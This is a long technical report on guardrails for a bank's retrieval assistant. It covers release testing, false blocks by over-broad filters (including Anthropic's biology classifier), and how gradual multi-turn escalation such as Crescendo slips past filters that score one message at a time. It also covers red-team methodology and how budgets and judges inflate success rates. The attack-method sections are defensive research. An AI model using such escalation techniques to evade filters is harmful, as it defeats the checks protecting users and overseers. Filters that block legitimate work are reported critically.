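Before the release starts, the bank should also decide what would stop it, as *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) recommends for features that influence what users do. The new version should block about 12 messages a day in the small group, including attacks. If the slow check stopped responding, that number would rise to about 52 if the application blocked everything awaiting a verdict, or fall to zero if it let everything through. So the bank needs an alarm for too few blocks as well as too many. Neither alarm would detect a version that blocked the right number of messages but the wrong ones, so people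 still need to read a sample of messages.

Reversing a release is quick if the old version is still running. *A Framework for Rapidly Developing and Deploying Protection* (2025) describes a platform that adds each new guardrail version alongside the old one instead of overwriting it, so operators can switch back immediately. The design is a response to past cases in which security vendors' updates accidentally produced so many false positives that they broke customers' systems. Uber distributes its policies as settings, separate from the software that runs the model, and can restore an old policy in the same way.

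Going back to the old filter doesn't undo a harmful answer that a customer has already read. It may also no longer suit the assistant if the bank has since changed the answering model or the documents.

On the assumptions above, labelling takes more than a week, shadow mode takes a week, the wait for one committee averages another week, and the canary release takes two days. The bank would need more than three weeks to test and release a change that an engineer could write in an afternoon. A fault found in shadow mode could add two weeks, because the corrected version would have to repeat the earlier tests.

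### How Anthropic narrowed a filter

Anthropic has published a dated account of one change. It launched Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 with filters that deliberately caught most requests about biology and chemistry. When a filter fired, the system switched to a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, which Anthropic calls a fallback, and notified the user.

According to the launch post, the filters would sometimes catch harmless requests, and they triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. That figure covers every subject and includes correctly flagged requests, so it isn't a false-positive rate. In June, outside testers found higher rates on benchmark tasks, which differ from ordinary traffic. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* reports that the testing company Artificial Analysis recorded fallbacks on roughly 8% of its tasks, mostly science questions. Another company, Vals AI, reported refusals on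 nearly 100% of biology and cybersecurity questions.

Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (7 August 2026) describes how the company revised its classifier over the previous several weeks. Staff rewrote the classifier's rules to describe harmless uses in detail and asked experts inside and outside the company for comments. They then made new training data from the rules, retrained the classifier and checked that it still generally caught harmful requests and dual-use ones, which could serve good or bad ends. In Anthropic's tests, biology-related fallbacks fell by about 85%.

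Much of this work has to happen in sequence because the training data depends on the rules. If an expert objects to the rules late in the process, the team may have to make new data and retrain the model.

The 85% figure counts all fallbacks, whether or not the request was harmless. If the new classifier misses few of the requests it should catch, most of the old fallbacks must have been for requests that Anthropic is now willing to allow. But the company gives no recall figure, and no false-positive rate from before or after the change. Fable 5 still falls back on dual-use requests in virology, toxicology and molecular design, so many legitimate researchers remain blocked by policy.

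The announcement came 59 days after the launch, although the model was unavailable for nearly three weeks of that period. Anthropic could have narrowed the filter before launch, but says this would have delayed the model by weeks or months. It chose to release the model early, leaving biology users with the broader filter. The case shows the steps that a change can require, but not how long they would take a typical company, because Fable 5 is a general assistant and Anthropic develops both the model and its filters.

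### Few dates from retrieval assistants

Companies that run retrieval assistants seldom publish the dates of guardrail changes. GOV.UK Chat has one of the better public records, but even that doesn't show how long it took to reduce false blocks.

*Output guardrails*, a decision record dated 9 July 2024, explains how the team chose its first check on answers. Red-team testing had exposed problems that the developers didn't think they could fix by rewriting the model's instructions. As at Anthropic, the release date took priority. To meet the deadline for a live pilot, the team chose a single call to GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, and dropped a plan to compare it with a specially trained model. They put off assessing the false-positive rate until the system was in live use.

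*5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (Government Digital Service, 2026) reports that 10,136 people asked 23,838 questions in a web pilot, and 641 people later asked 2,670 in a four-week app pilot. The team counted 508 attempts to trick the assistant into a harmful or inappropriate answer and says its guardrails stopped them all. It gives no count of harmless questions that the guardrails blocked. The assistant now answers 88% of questions within its scope, but the other 12% could include failed searches and unclear questions as well as false blocks.

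The team began with a prototype in July 2023 and announced wider access in 2026, but those years cover the development of the whole assistant, not only the work on false positives. There are few measurements of how long it takes to reduce false positives, though there are good explanations for why it is slow. The team is considering showing answers as the model writes them. Users liked this in tests, but it would require redesigning some of the guardrails.

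### Why missed attacks get fixed first

The bank's security manager has good reason to ask for another round of tests before approving the change. If two more attacks a day get through, the manager may have to explain each one that does damage, and a missed attack can lead to an investigation. A customer who gets a false block may just leave without complaining, and the 800 more customers a day who would get an answer won't thank the manager for it.

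Anthropic's response to the Amazon report illustrates the difference. The US government restricted the model on 12 June, and by 30 June Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases. The company accepted that it would also flag harmless coding requests more often. The biology update, which helped legitimate users, came more than five weeks later. The two aren't directly comparable, since the government's order had led Anthropic to take the whole product offline, and blocking one technique is a smaller job than rewriting the rules for biology. Still, false blocks rarely come with a report, a deadline and powerful people waiting for an answer, as the bypass did.

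According to GOV.UK Chat's 2024 record, its developers were particularly concerned about false positives but considered missed harmful answers acceptable because the pilot was closed to the general public. A small trial group can therefore make it easier to try a looser filter.

Complaints can draw some attention to false blocks. SC Media's *Anthropic's Opus 4.7 safeguards reportedly hinder legitimate use, sparking user complaints* counts more than 30 reports in April 2026 from users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, about blocks on apparently harmless work. The examples include prompts in Russian and cybersecurity teaching material. The count can't be turned into a rate because it doesn't include the number of requests. Axios' *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 4.7, concedes it trails unreleased Mythos* (2026) dates the model's release to 16 April, so the new filter was in place for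 only part of the month.

Some companies that receive such complaints can't fix the cause. Cursor, a code editor that uses models from several developers, replied in the forum thread *Opus 4.7 is unusable. every request blocked by anthropic usage policy* that the blocks came from Anthropic and that it only passed them on. It suggested switching to another model. A bank that rents its filter could also have to wait for its supplier to make a change, then test that change on its own traffic.

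Telling users about every block would reveal more false positives, but it would also help attackers. Fable 5 originally had a hidden safeguard for requests about developing advanced AI models. In a statement quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, Anthropic said that people can probe a visible safeguard, so it has to be robust, which takes time. A hidden one could be narrower and produce very few false positives. But Anthropic decided that hiding the safeguard had been a mistake and made it visible. A spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that users might see more false positives while the company refined its classifiers.

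The bank can correct some of the imbalance without revealing anything to attackers. Each week, it could investigate a few confirmed false blocks as it would missed attacks, naming a person responsible for each and setting a date for the fix.

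## How gradual escalation passes a filter that reads one message at a time

An attacker who spreads a request over a conversation can get past the bank's filter even if the filter judges every message sensibly.

### Why no message crosses the line

Suppose a conversation has n messages and the filter gives them the scores s₁ to sₙ. With a threshold of τ, a single-turn filter blocks something only if

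max(s₁, s₂, …, sₙ) > τ

If five successive messages score 0.1, 0.2, 0.35, 0.5 and 0.6, a filter with a threshold of 0.8 lets them all through. The steady rise makes no difference, because the filter scores each message without any record of the earlier ones.

The language model does have that record, because the application sends it the earlier messages and answers each time. If m stands for a message and a for an answer, the two work like this:

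score of the fifth message = filter(m₅)

fifth answer = model(m₁, a₁, m₂, a₂, m₃, a₃, m₄, a₄, m₅)

Because the filter scores each message separately, two conversations can end with the same message and the same score but get very different answers from the model. If the harm depends on the combination of messages, they can all reach the model without any one of them crossing the threshold.

Mishra and colleagues define this kind of failure by three conditions: the conversation as a whole breaks the policy, every exchange scores below the threshold, and a filter that used the history could have detected the problem. The last condition excludes cases no filter could catch, such as a criminal who asks one ordinary question.

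Harmless conversations can produce the same scores. A customer whose card has been cloned might begin by asking about a strange charge and end by asking how thieves get PINs. Each message should pass, and so should the conversation as a whole.

*Beyond Single-Turn Privacy* (Khaderi, Makhlouf and Zhioua, 2026) measured how much conversation history can change what a model discloses. The study counted the real email addresses and phone numbers disclosed over ten messages by three small, older language models whose training data included emails from the energy company Enron. The simplest attack followed a fixed script, so the attacker's messages were the same whether or not the application kept the history. With retrieval on, the models disclosed 3.6 to 4.9 times as much when the application kept the whole conversation as when it cleared the history after every turn. Keeping only the previous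 turn led to about as much disclosure as keeping the whole conversation.

A filter that read only the current message would have classified the scripted messages the same way in both conditions. The study didn't test any filters, though, and the leaked details came from the models' training data, not from retrieved documents. The effect may be much larger or smaller in a modern assistant.

### Crescendo

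The best-known attack of this kind is Crescendo, which three Microsoft researchers made public in 2024 and presented at the USENIX Security conference in 2025 (Russinovich, Salem and Eldan, *Great, Now Write an Article About That*). The attacker opens with a general question about a subject, then refers back to the model's replies while moving towards something the model would refuse to write if asked directly.

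*Crescendo* (Russinovich and Salem, 2025) reports manual tests of the attack on 15 forbidden tasks. The targets were GPT-4, Gemini Pro, Gemini Ultra, Claude 2, Claude 3 and the 70-billion-parameter versions of LLaMA-2 and LLaMA-3, and the attack worked on all of them for most tasks. An automated version, in which GPT-4 wrote the attacker's messages, succeeded on 49 of 50 tasks against GPT-4 and on all 50 against Gemini Pro. Those counts include any task on which at least one attempt worked. The average success rates were lower, at 56.2% for GPT-4 and 82.6% for Gemini Pro. All of these models are now outdated, so the figures are poor evidence of how often such attacks succeed today.

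A milder experiment helps explain why the attack works. The researchers tried to get a model to write a paragraph containing a swear word. Three gradual requests succeeded 99.9% of the time, but without the first request the success rate was only 17.3%. When the last request named the word instead of referring back to it, the rate fell below 1%. So the wording that worked best would also give a single-turn filter the least to detect.

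Escalation also works much better than repetition. Li, Wulianghai and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, compared three approaches on four models: asking directly, asking again with minor rewording after each refusal, and escalating gradually. GPT-4o complied with 12% of the direct requests, 18% of the repeated ones and 71% of the gradual ones. For Llama-3.3-70B, the figures were 5%, 9% and 44%. A bank that only looks for customers who keep resending a refused question would miss gradual escalation, the more effective attack.

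Crescendo mainly tests models' refusals. The researchers used two commercial moderation services to score the answers, not to block them. In some manual tests on Gemini, a filter blocked the answer after the model had written it. The researchers confirmed this by repeating the attack on a version without the filter. They also tried two defences that add a safety reminder to every prompt. These made the attack less successful on some tasks, but it still worked in many cases, especially with more turns. In 2025, Russinovich and Salem knew of no defence against multi-turn attacks other than output filters.

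They add that the attack doesn't work against systems that keep no conversation history. The bank could clear the history after each message, but then its customers couldn't ask follow-up questions.

### Four families of attack

Li, Wulianghai and colleagues reviewed 45 multi-turn attack methods and sorted them into four families. The families overlap, and Crescendo belongs to both dialogue escalation and strategy refinement.

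| Family | What the attacker does | What a defender has to examine |
|---|---|---|
| Dialogue escalation | Uses harmless-looking messages to make a later forbidden request seem natural | The whole conversation |
| Strategy refinement | Keeps one goal and plans or revises the route towards it | Usually the whole conversation |
| Trajectory branching | Explores several related conversations and uses the results of each to guide the others | All the related conversations together |
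| Session splitting | Divides the goal among separate conversations and combines the answers afterwards | All the separate conversations together |

Trajectory branching and session splitting can defeat even a filter that reads a whole conversation. If the bank lets people use its assistant without logging in, it may have no reliable way to tell that five conversations came from one person. It is less clear how well these two attacks work, because the researchers analysed them only theoretically and ran experiments only on dialogue escalation and strategy refinement.

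### The input filter, the model and the output filter

An attacker gets a forbidden answer from the bank's assistant only if the input filter passes every message, the model answers, and the output filter passes the answer. The five messages that score at most 0.6 would pass the input filter, but the model might still refuse the last one, or the output filter might block the answer.

*HRGuard* (Tan, Igarashi and Echizen, 2026) provides some evidence on how filters perform in longer conversations. The researchers wrote 1,000 five-turn conversations about personal relationships. In half, the user wants help manipulating somebody and asks for increasingly practical assistance. In the other half, the user may be a victim and wants protection. The researchers then applied three general filters, which judged one turn at a time, to transcripts from four language models.

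Without a filter, the models gave harmful help in 36% to 47% of all conversations, and so in most of those with a manipulative user. Llama Guard reduced the share to between 23% and 30%. ShieldGemma and Qwen3Guard made little difference, leaving it between 36% and 45%.

The filters may have failed partly because of the subject of the requests rather than the number of turns. General filters look for things like violence and fraud, and their policies may not cover much of what a manipulative partner would ask for. To separate the two explanations, the researchers would have needed to test the filters on the same requests written as single, complete messages.

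An output filter has a better chance than an input filter of catching gradual escalation, because a useful answer usually has to be specific even when all the attacker's messages are vague. In Unit 42's tests, the output filters often had nothing to block because the model had already refused. In a successful escalation the model doesn't refuse, so the output filter has a harmful answer to examine.

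Tests on single exchanges support this. *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* trained classifiers to detect harmful exchanges and tested them on a set in which only 3.6% were harmful. When DeBERTa-v3, a small classifier, received only the prompt, about 46% of the exchanges it flagged were harmful. When the trained classifiers also received the answer, that share rose to between 58% and 64%. The comparison somewhat favours including the answer, because all of these classifiers had been trained on prompts and answers together. Classifiers that weren't built to read answers gained nothing from receiving them.

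A filter can also receive the answer but make little use of it. *HaloGuard 2.0* (2026), which describes an output filter, explains that nearly every harmful answer in typical training collections is harmful from its first word. A filter can score well on such a collection by judging only the question. It would then do badly on an escalation, where the last question looks harmless and only the answer reveals the attack. The bank should test its output filter on harmful answers to innocent-looking questions before relying on it.

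An output filter that judges each answer separately has the same weakness as the input filter. Even if it reads each answer properly, it can miss an escalation when the forbidden content is spread across several answers. Suppose an attacker wants to impersonate a member of the bank's staff. The assistant might give the person's job title in one answer, their office in another and their working hours in a third. Mishra and colleagues call this aggregation leakage, because each detail is harmless until combined with the others.

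An answer can also look harmless only because the filter lacks context. Berlin and Swanda label whole conversations instead of single messages partly for this reason. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), a later paper from Anthropic, gives the example of coded language. If an attacker and a model substitute an innocent word for a dangerous one, the answer alone may contain nothing suspicious, while the question can reveal what the word means. But if the attacker introduced the code three messages earlier, a filter that receives only the latest question and answer won't have the message that explains it.

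### Why a higher threshold gives the attacker more room

Raising the threshold is the simplest way to reduce false positives, but it also makes escalation easier. If the threshold rises from 0.8 to 0.9, a conversation whose highest-scoring message gets 0.85 now passes. The attacker can be more direct at each step and may need fewer steps.

Lowering the threshold to 0.55 would block the last message of the five-message attack, which scores 0.6, but it would also block more harmless messages. If 1% of harmless messages score above 0.8 and 4% score above 0.55, the bank would block about 4,000 harmless messages a day instead of 1,000. The filter would still stop the attacker only at the final step, and the attacker could reword that message until it scored 0.5 and try again.

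The bank's earlier estimate, that raising the threshold would prevent 140 false blocks for each extra missed attack, therefore left out any escalations that the higher threshold might let through. If one more escalation succeeded each day, the figure would fall to about 117. The bank can't check the assumption of one a day by rerunning its stored attacks, because each of them is a single message.

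Adding an exception for one exact sentence that customers often send also reduces false positives, but it gives an attacker almost no new way past the filter. A filter that better separates harmless from harmful messages could block fewer harmless ones without letting each step of an attack become more direct.

The slower second check the bank chose wouldn't catch the five-message attack, because the fast filter flagged none of the five. If the filter did flag a message in another escalation, the slower check might well release it as harmless unless it also received the earlier messages.

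### Evidence from retrieval assistants

Little published evidence shows how gradual escalation works against a complete retrieval assistant, with search, conversation history and filters in place. *Beyond Knowledge to Agency* (2025) notes that even safety tests designed for finance have mostly used single messages. *Risk-Adjusted Harm Scoring for Automated Red Teaming for LLMs in Financial Services* (2026) describes a test that continues over several turns when a single message fails, but it targets a language model, not a whole assistant.

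Retrieval adds a step that could help or hinder an attacker. Searching for "And if I send it abroad?" would turn up little of use, so many assistants rewrite follow-up questions before searching. *Sifei at SemEval-2026 Task 8* (2026), an entry in a competition on multi-turn retrieval, used GPT-5.2 to turn the last message into a question that makes sense on its own, then searched with both the original and the rewrite. At the bank, the rewrite might be "What does the bank charge for a transfer abroad?"

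A filter placed after the rewriting step scores a complete question instead of six ambiguous words. Rewriting could therefore raise the score of a deliberately vague message in an escalation. But the rewriter adds only what the search needs, so the new question could still look harmless when the conversation as a whole is not. Tests comparing the two filter positions are hard to find, but a bank could run one cheaply by scoring the original and rewritten versions of each message in shadow mode.

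There is more evidence on attackers who try to copy a company's documents through its assistant. Qi, Sahu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Knowledge-Extraction Attack and Defense on Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, ran six such attacks on four collections of text, including medical questions and company emails. One defence used a language model to judge each query by itself before the search. It blocked most queries from the five attacks that used open instructions to repeat the documents, but was ineffective against the sixth, which used a series of ordinary-looking questions about the subject.

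The ordinary-looking questions gave the attacker less new material. With no defence in place, about 25% of the passages they retrieved were new, compared with 61% for the attack that had the widest coverage. The assistant also tended to paraphrase instead of copying, so its answers leaked less of the original text. The experiment treated each query separately and kept no conversation history, so the result doesn't measure how earlier messages influence the model. But it is evidence that a filter can judge individual queries well and still let someone collect a document store piece by piece. This matters much more if the bank's store contains internal fraud procedures than if it contains only public fee pages.

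The assistant can also drift into giving advice it isn't supposed to give, even when the customer is honest. *Between the Lines* (Li, Williams and colleagues, 2026) studies this problem at the investment company BlackRock. In the United States, investment advice typically means a recommendation to buy, sell or hold particular securities, based on the customer's circumstances. A customer might mention being close to retirement in one message and ask about a bond fund three messages later. If the assistant then writes that the fund suits people near retirement, that sentence is general information on its own, but it could amount to a recommendation in that conversation.

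The researchers generated artificial conversations and had language models classify whether each contained investment advice. In some, the risk rose step by step, while in others the advice emerged from the context and no single sentence revealed it. The models did substantially worse on the second kind, even when their instructions included suitable examples. Language models also wrote the conversations and supplied the reference labels, so some apparent mistakes may be labelling errors. Still, the result suggests that an escalation with steadily rising scores, such as 0.1 to 0.6, may be one of the easier cases to detect. A conversation that drifts into advice might score 0.2, 0.1, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.2, leaving the bank with neither a high score nor a rising trend to act on.

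## Running a multi-turn red-team test and reading its results

The bank needs a red team to find out whether gradual escalation works against its assistant. A red team is a group of people or programs that attack a system, with its owner's permission, to find its weaknesses. The result is usually an attack success rate, the share of attempts or goals that a judge counts as successful. That rate can change several-fold depending on the testers' choices, so the bank should make those choices before testing starts.

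### Planning the test

The red team should attack a copy of the deployed assistant that has invented customers and keeps the bank's instructions, document store, conversation history and filters switched on. Testing the language model alone would leave out everything the bank has added.

Each goal should name something the bank's policy forbids, such as revealing another customer's address or recommending a particular fund, and explain how to recognise it. Borrowing a public list of harmful requests is quicker, but some items may not break any rule. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, checked the ten political prompts in one published set against the OpenAI policy they were meant to violate. They found that answering only one would clearly break the policy, while seven were borderline and two were clearly allowed.

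Where possible, the bank should define a successful attack by something it can look up. For example, it can put a made-up address in a test customer's record and search the assistant's answers for it. *APort Vault* (Uchibeke, 2026) took this approach with a simulated bank agent that could send money. The study replayed 4,371 attacks, written by people in a public prize contest, against 14 language models. An attack counted only if a payment reached a recipient the policy didn't permit. In one configuration, the models requested a payment in 79.4% of tests, but money went to a forbidden recipient in only 25 of 34,972. Most of the requests named an approved recipient, so counting every request as a successful attack would have greatly overstated the number of successes. Uchibeke founded the company that makes the payment check tested in the study, but the count is based on recorded payments,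 not on anyone's opinion of them.

The bank then limits how many conversations and messages the attacker can use. Suppose it chooses 60 goals and allows five conversations per goal, each with at most ten messages from the attacker. That makes 300 conversations and up to 3,000 messages. Rewording a refused message counts toward the ten, and starting again counts toward the five. Without such limits, a patient tester would report a higher success rate than a hurried one against the same filter.

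Within the budget, the red team should be free to adapt its messages to the assistant's answers. Replaying old conversations takes less work, but the later messages in them respond to answers that a new version of the assistant may not give. When Uchibeke replayed 2,809 attacks as whole conversations, 73 worked against at least one of the 14 models, and none worked against more than five. So an old attack can fail against a new model even if the new model is no safer overall.

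The same judge, with the same written instructions, should evaluate every version of the assistant. People should check a sample of its verdicts, including some conversations it marked as failed attacks.

The bank also needs 300 harmless conversations of the same lengths and on the same subjects. If its input filter blocks 1% of harmless messages, each independently of the others, then 9.6% of harmless ten-message conversations (1 − 0.99¹⁰) will contain a block. A filter that interrupts 10% of ten-message attacks may therefore have detected nothing. The harmless set should include people with good reasons to ask awkward questions, such as a customer whose card has been cloned. Tan and colleagues did this in their test on personal relationships, where half the conversations came from possible victims. *APort Vault* has no harmless traffic, so, as Uchibeke warns, its results can't show how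 often the payment check would block legitimate customers.

Finally, the log should record which layer stopped each attempt: the input filter, the model's own refusal, the output filter or a limit on account access. If the bank rents its model, the supplier's filters need a separate entry. In Uchibeke's tests, suppliers' input filters rejected 582 prompts before they reached the model, 538 of them intended for GPT-6 Astra. If the log had recorded only whether money moved, the model would have appeared to resist all of them.

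### What tests without a company's filters show

Much of the published evidence comes from language models without a company's own filters around them. Conley and Chang (2026), in *Proprietary Problems*, a study by the technology company Cisco, tested 15 closed models with 30,090 single prompts and 6,986 multi-turn attacks. Success rates ranged from 2.19% to 64.91% for single prompts and from 7.89% to 88.30% for multi-turn attacks. Nine of the models show how differently the two rates can behave:

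| Model | Single prompts | Multi-turn attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.19% | 11.16% |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.74% | 24.68% |
| GPT-5.2 | 4.74% | 23.50% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.10% | 73.35% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning on | 23.98% | 43.47% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning off | 34.15% | 88.30% |
| Amazon Nova 2 Lite | 34.05% | 7.89% |
| Amazon Nova Lite | 63.61% | 28.87% |
| Amazon Nova Micro | 64.91% | 30.85% |

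Nova 2 Lite had the lowest multi-turn rate in the study and Grok 4.1 Fast without reasoning had the highest, although their single-prompt rates were almost the same. A company that compared only their single-prompt results would have missed this difference. Turning on Grok's reasoning halved its multi-turn rate, so a company should also test the exact settings it plans to use.

Gradual escalation had the lowest success rate of the five multi-turn strategies in the main comparison, at 20.04% across all models, and role-play had the highest, at 29.89%. A red team that tries only escalation could therefore miss attacks that are more likely to succeed.

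The large gaps for GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Pro are unlikely to be due to chance. Each model faced about 466 multi-turn attacks, but these came from only about 97 conversations. Even if we count each conversation as a single result, GPT-5.4's rate of 24.68% has a margin of error of about 9 percentage points, which leaves it far above 2.74%.

The study reports the share of attacks that succeeded, which makes it harder to tell how many conversations contained a success. Conversations contained about 4.8 attacks on average. If each had about that many, Claude Opus 4.5's rate of 11.16% could mean that anywhere from 11% to 54% of conversations contained at least one success. The bank should report success rates per attack and per conversation to avoid this ambiguity.

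The prompts also make the absolute rates a poor estimate of risk in ordinary use. Cisco's team chose to include prompts with high success rates, and Conley and Chang relied on existing labels without rechecking them. They don't report matching the goals in the two sets, so the gap between a model's two rates may be partly due to different requests.

Newer models have since succeeded these, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, both of which Uchibeke tested. More importantly for the bank, the study didn't include the system prompts or content filters that a company would add. Cisco concludes in its summary that protection has to move outside the model, and mentions its product AI Defense, so it has a commercial interest in that conclusion. The results give customers a reason to want further protection, but no evidence that a filter would provide it.

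### How the budget and the judge change the rate

In *MT-JailBench*, Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026) measured how much published success rates depend on test conditions. They ran five multi-turn attack methods on 159 harmful goals from HarmBench. At first, each method used its own judge and original settings, which allowed up to 50 exchanges with the target model. The researchers then limited every method to ten exchanges, with at most three retries per turn and no fresh starts. Separately, they counted an attack as successful only if three judges agreed.

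The smaller budget cut ActorBreaker's success rate on GPT-4o from 64.8% to 30.8% but hardly affected some other methods. Crescendo's rate rose from 74.2% to 79.3%, a difference of eight goals that could easily be chance. Requiring all three judges to agree had the largest effect on another method, FITD, whose rate on GPT-4o fell from 86.8% to 17.6%.

Applying both controls changed the ranking:

| Method | GPT-4o, original conditions | GPT-4o, both controls | GPT-5, original conditions | GPT-5, both controls |
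|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoA | 92.5% | 44.7% | 81.1% | 11.3% |
| XTeaming | 87.9% | 59.8% | 56.6% | 25.2% |
| FITD | 86.8% | 17.6% | 71.1% | 7.6% |
| Crescendo | 74.2% | 67.3% | 24.1% | 18.3% |
| ActorBreaker | 64.8% | 19.5% | 35.2% | 10.7% |

Under the original conditions, Crescendo ranked fourth of the five attacks on GPT-4o and last on GPT-5. With both controls, it ranked first on GPT-4o and second on GPT-5. A bank that chose its test attacks by published success rates could easily have picked weaker ones than Crescendo.

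The lower figures may be no more accurate than the higher ones, because requiring agreement lets any one judge reject a real success. If three judges each caught 80% of real successes and erred independently, all three would catch only 51% of them. The controls make the methods easier to compare, but the bank would still need human labels to know how many attacks worked.

Judges can also err in opposite directions. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (2026) compared automated verdicts with human labels on 596 answers. A classifier trained for the task found 97.4% of the harmful answers, but 16.5% of the answers it flagged were harmless. When three general chat models acted as judges, 81% to 94% of the answers they flagged were harmful, but they found only 6% to 65% of the harmful answers. A test using the worst of these would record only about six of every 100 harmful answers.

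Adding one sentence of refusal before a harmful answer changed the chat models' verdicts 39% to 88% of the time. A bank's assistant may apologise and then give the forbidden information anyway, so the human check should include answers that begin with a refusal.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) found even worse results when it tested judges on answers produced by several kinds of attack. On a set balanced between harmful and harmless answers, the judges did only slightly better than chance on average. Another automated judge had already flagged every answer in the set as harmful, so the cases were unusually difficult. A judge would probably do better on the full set of answers from a red-team test, since many of those are plain refusals.

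The paper also explains why false successes accumulate when an attacker gets many tries. The bank's plan allows up to 50 answers per goal. If the judge scores all 50 and wrongly marks 1% of harmless answers as harmful, the chance of at least one false success per goal is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 39%. The judge would report success on about 24 of the 60 goals even if the assistant never gave a harmful answer. The paper recommends collecting several flagged answers for each goal before relying on the result. The bank could instead have people read every flagged answer, since a test of this size would produce only a few dozen false ones.

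### Do extra turns help, or only extra tries?

A conversation gives an attacker more than one chance, so a high multi-turn success rate may result more from the number of tries than from gradual escalation. If each try works with probability p and the tries are independent, the chance that at least one of K tries works is 1 − (1 − p)ᴷ. A request that works 5% of the time has about a 40% chance of working at least once in ten tries, even without escalation.

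Chouldechova and colleagues showed how large this effect can be for single-message attacks. An earlier study had reported that plain harmful prompts worked 31% of the time on a small version of Llama 2 with one try each. When Chouldechova and colleagues sampled 50 answers per prompt, with a setting that made the answers highly random, at least one answer counted as a success for 83% of the prompts. The best of 17 more elaborate attack methods in the earlier study had reached 88% with about 50 tries. The judges weren't identical, so the 83% and 88% are only roughly comparable, but most of the elaborate method's apparent advantage disappeared when plain prompts also got 50 tries.

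The same arithmetic could account for some of Cisco's gaps. If every prompt had the same chance of working, about ten independent tries at GPT-5.4's single-prompt rate would produce its multi-turn rate, and about five would be enough for Claude Opus 4.5. In practice, some requests never work however often an attacker repeats them, so the real number would be higher. Extra tries can't explain the Nova models' results, because more chances at the same request can't make success less likely. Something else must have differed, such as the requests or the way those models handle a conversation.

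Other comparisons change both the attacker and the number of turns. *M2S* (2025) cites success rates above 70% for people attacking over several turns, compared with single digits for automated single-message attacks on strong defences. Skilled people might have written better single messages than the programs did, so the extra turns may not explain the whole gap.

Song, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *MultiBreak*, make the case that turns matter. They built a collection of 10,389 multi-turn attacks, using language models that they retrained on attacks that had worked. In one test they took 50 new harmful requests and gave each attack a single try:

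| Model | Original single prompt | 2–6 turns | 7–10 turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 14.0% | 16.8% | 17.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8.0% | 20.8% | 14.8% |
| Qwen3 8B | 8.0% | 14.8% | 16.8% |

Retries can't explain these differences, because no method got a second try. But the single prompts were the original requests, while the multi-turn versions came from models trained to write successful attacks, so some of the advantage may come from better wording. The differences are also fairly small for a test with only 50 requests, and on Llama the longer conversations succeeded less often than the shorter ones.

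The success rates for the full collection are much higher, reaching 74.8% with one try on GPT-4.1-mini when Llama Guard was the judge. This is partly because Song and colleagues kept a newly generated conversation only if it had succeeded in at least 75% of checks on a group of open models. That selection makes the collection useful for finding weaknesses, but the average attacker would succeed less often.

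In their results, allowing ten tries instead of one raised the rate on GPT-4.1-mini from 74.8% to 88.4%. For RedQueen, an older collection of multi-turn attacks, it raised the rate from 6.2% to 21.8%. Replacing Llama Guard with a GPT model as the judge raised RedQueen's one-try rate even more, from 6.2% to 58.2%. Neither judge was reliable on every model. On the DeepSeek model, the GPT judge agreed with human labels only 13.4% of the time. Llama Guard agreed 77.2% of the time but wrongly flagged 60% of the harmless answers.

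Uchibeke tested the same human-written attacks in two forms, as the last message alone and as the attacker's full sequence of messages. With no payment check, the last messages led to ten forbidden payments in about 39,300 tests, and the full sequences led to 130 in about 37,500. But 112 of those 130 came from one category of attack, and nearly all of the 112 involved a forged record suggesting that the recipient had already passed a check. All the other categories together produced nine forbidden payments from last messages and 18 from full sequences. The forged record worked on seven of the 14 models, and those seven didn't include GPT-6 Astra or Claude Fable 5.1.

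One weakness of this comparison is that the last message of a conversation often makes little sense without the rest, so it isn't the best single message an attacker could write. The result is still good evidence that a large average advantage for multi-turn attacks can come from one technique. A bank could check for that by reporting success separately for each kind of attack.

The strongest evidence that spreading an attack over several turns helps in itself is still the comparison by Li, Wulianghai and colleagues, in which escalation worked on GPT-4o about four times as often as rewording refused requests. Crescendo also had a high success rate on GPT-4o with only ten exchanges, which suggests that it doesn't depend on a long search. Both results come from an older model. Together, the studies suggest that gradual escalation can be much more effective than repetition, but that many published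 success rates exaggerate its advantage because they also include extra tries, lenient judges or attacks chosen because they had worked.

The bank can answer this question for its own assistant by adding a control group. For each goal, the red team would send up to 50 messages, each in a new conversation, and compare the result with five conversations of ten messages. Testers should be equally free to adapt in both groups. If the separate messages succeed just as often, limiting repeated attempts or improving the single-message filter may help most. If the conversations succeed more often, the bank has a reason to pay for a filter that reads the earlier messages.

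### What the success rate says about the filter

Suppose the red team runs the 300 attack conversations with the filters on, then makes another 300 attempts at the same goals with them off. The bank also runs its 300 harmless conversations with the filters on. These invented results assign each failed attack to the layer that stopped the final attempt, and each interrupted harmless conversation to the first layer that blocked or refused a message:

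| Outcome | Attacks, filters on | Attacks, filters off | Harmless, filters on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stopped by the input filter | 45 | – | 27 |
| Refused by the model | 180 | 225 | 3 |
| Stopped by the output filter | 45 | – | 6 |
| Attack succeeded, or customer got an answer | 30 | 75 | 264 |

With the filters on, 10% of this red team's attacks succeeded, compared with 25% without them, so the filters stopped about 60% of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded. The 10% figure alone wouldn't have shown this, because a model that refuses most attacks on its own could produce the same figure with a useless filter.

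The input filter stopped 15% of the attacks and the output filter stopped another 15%, but the input filter interrupted 9% of the harmless conversations, compared with 2% for the output filter. Much of the input filter's apparent success may therefore just be its usual rate of false positives. Before spending money on the input filter, the bank could rerun the attacks with only the output filter on. If about 10% still succeeded, the input filter would be adding little protection against escalation.

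The 30 successes might involve 18 different goals. The bank could then truthfully report a success rate of 10% of conversations or 30% of goals. The second figure is more relevant if one leak could do serious damage, but it depends more on how many conversations the red team had for each goal.

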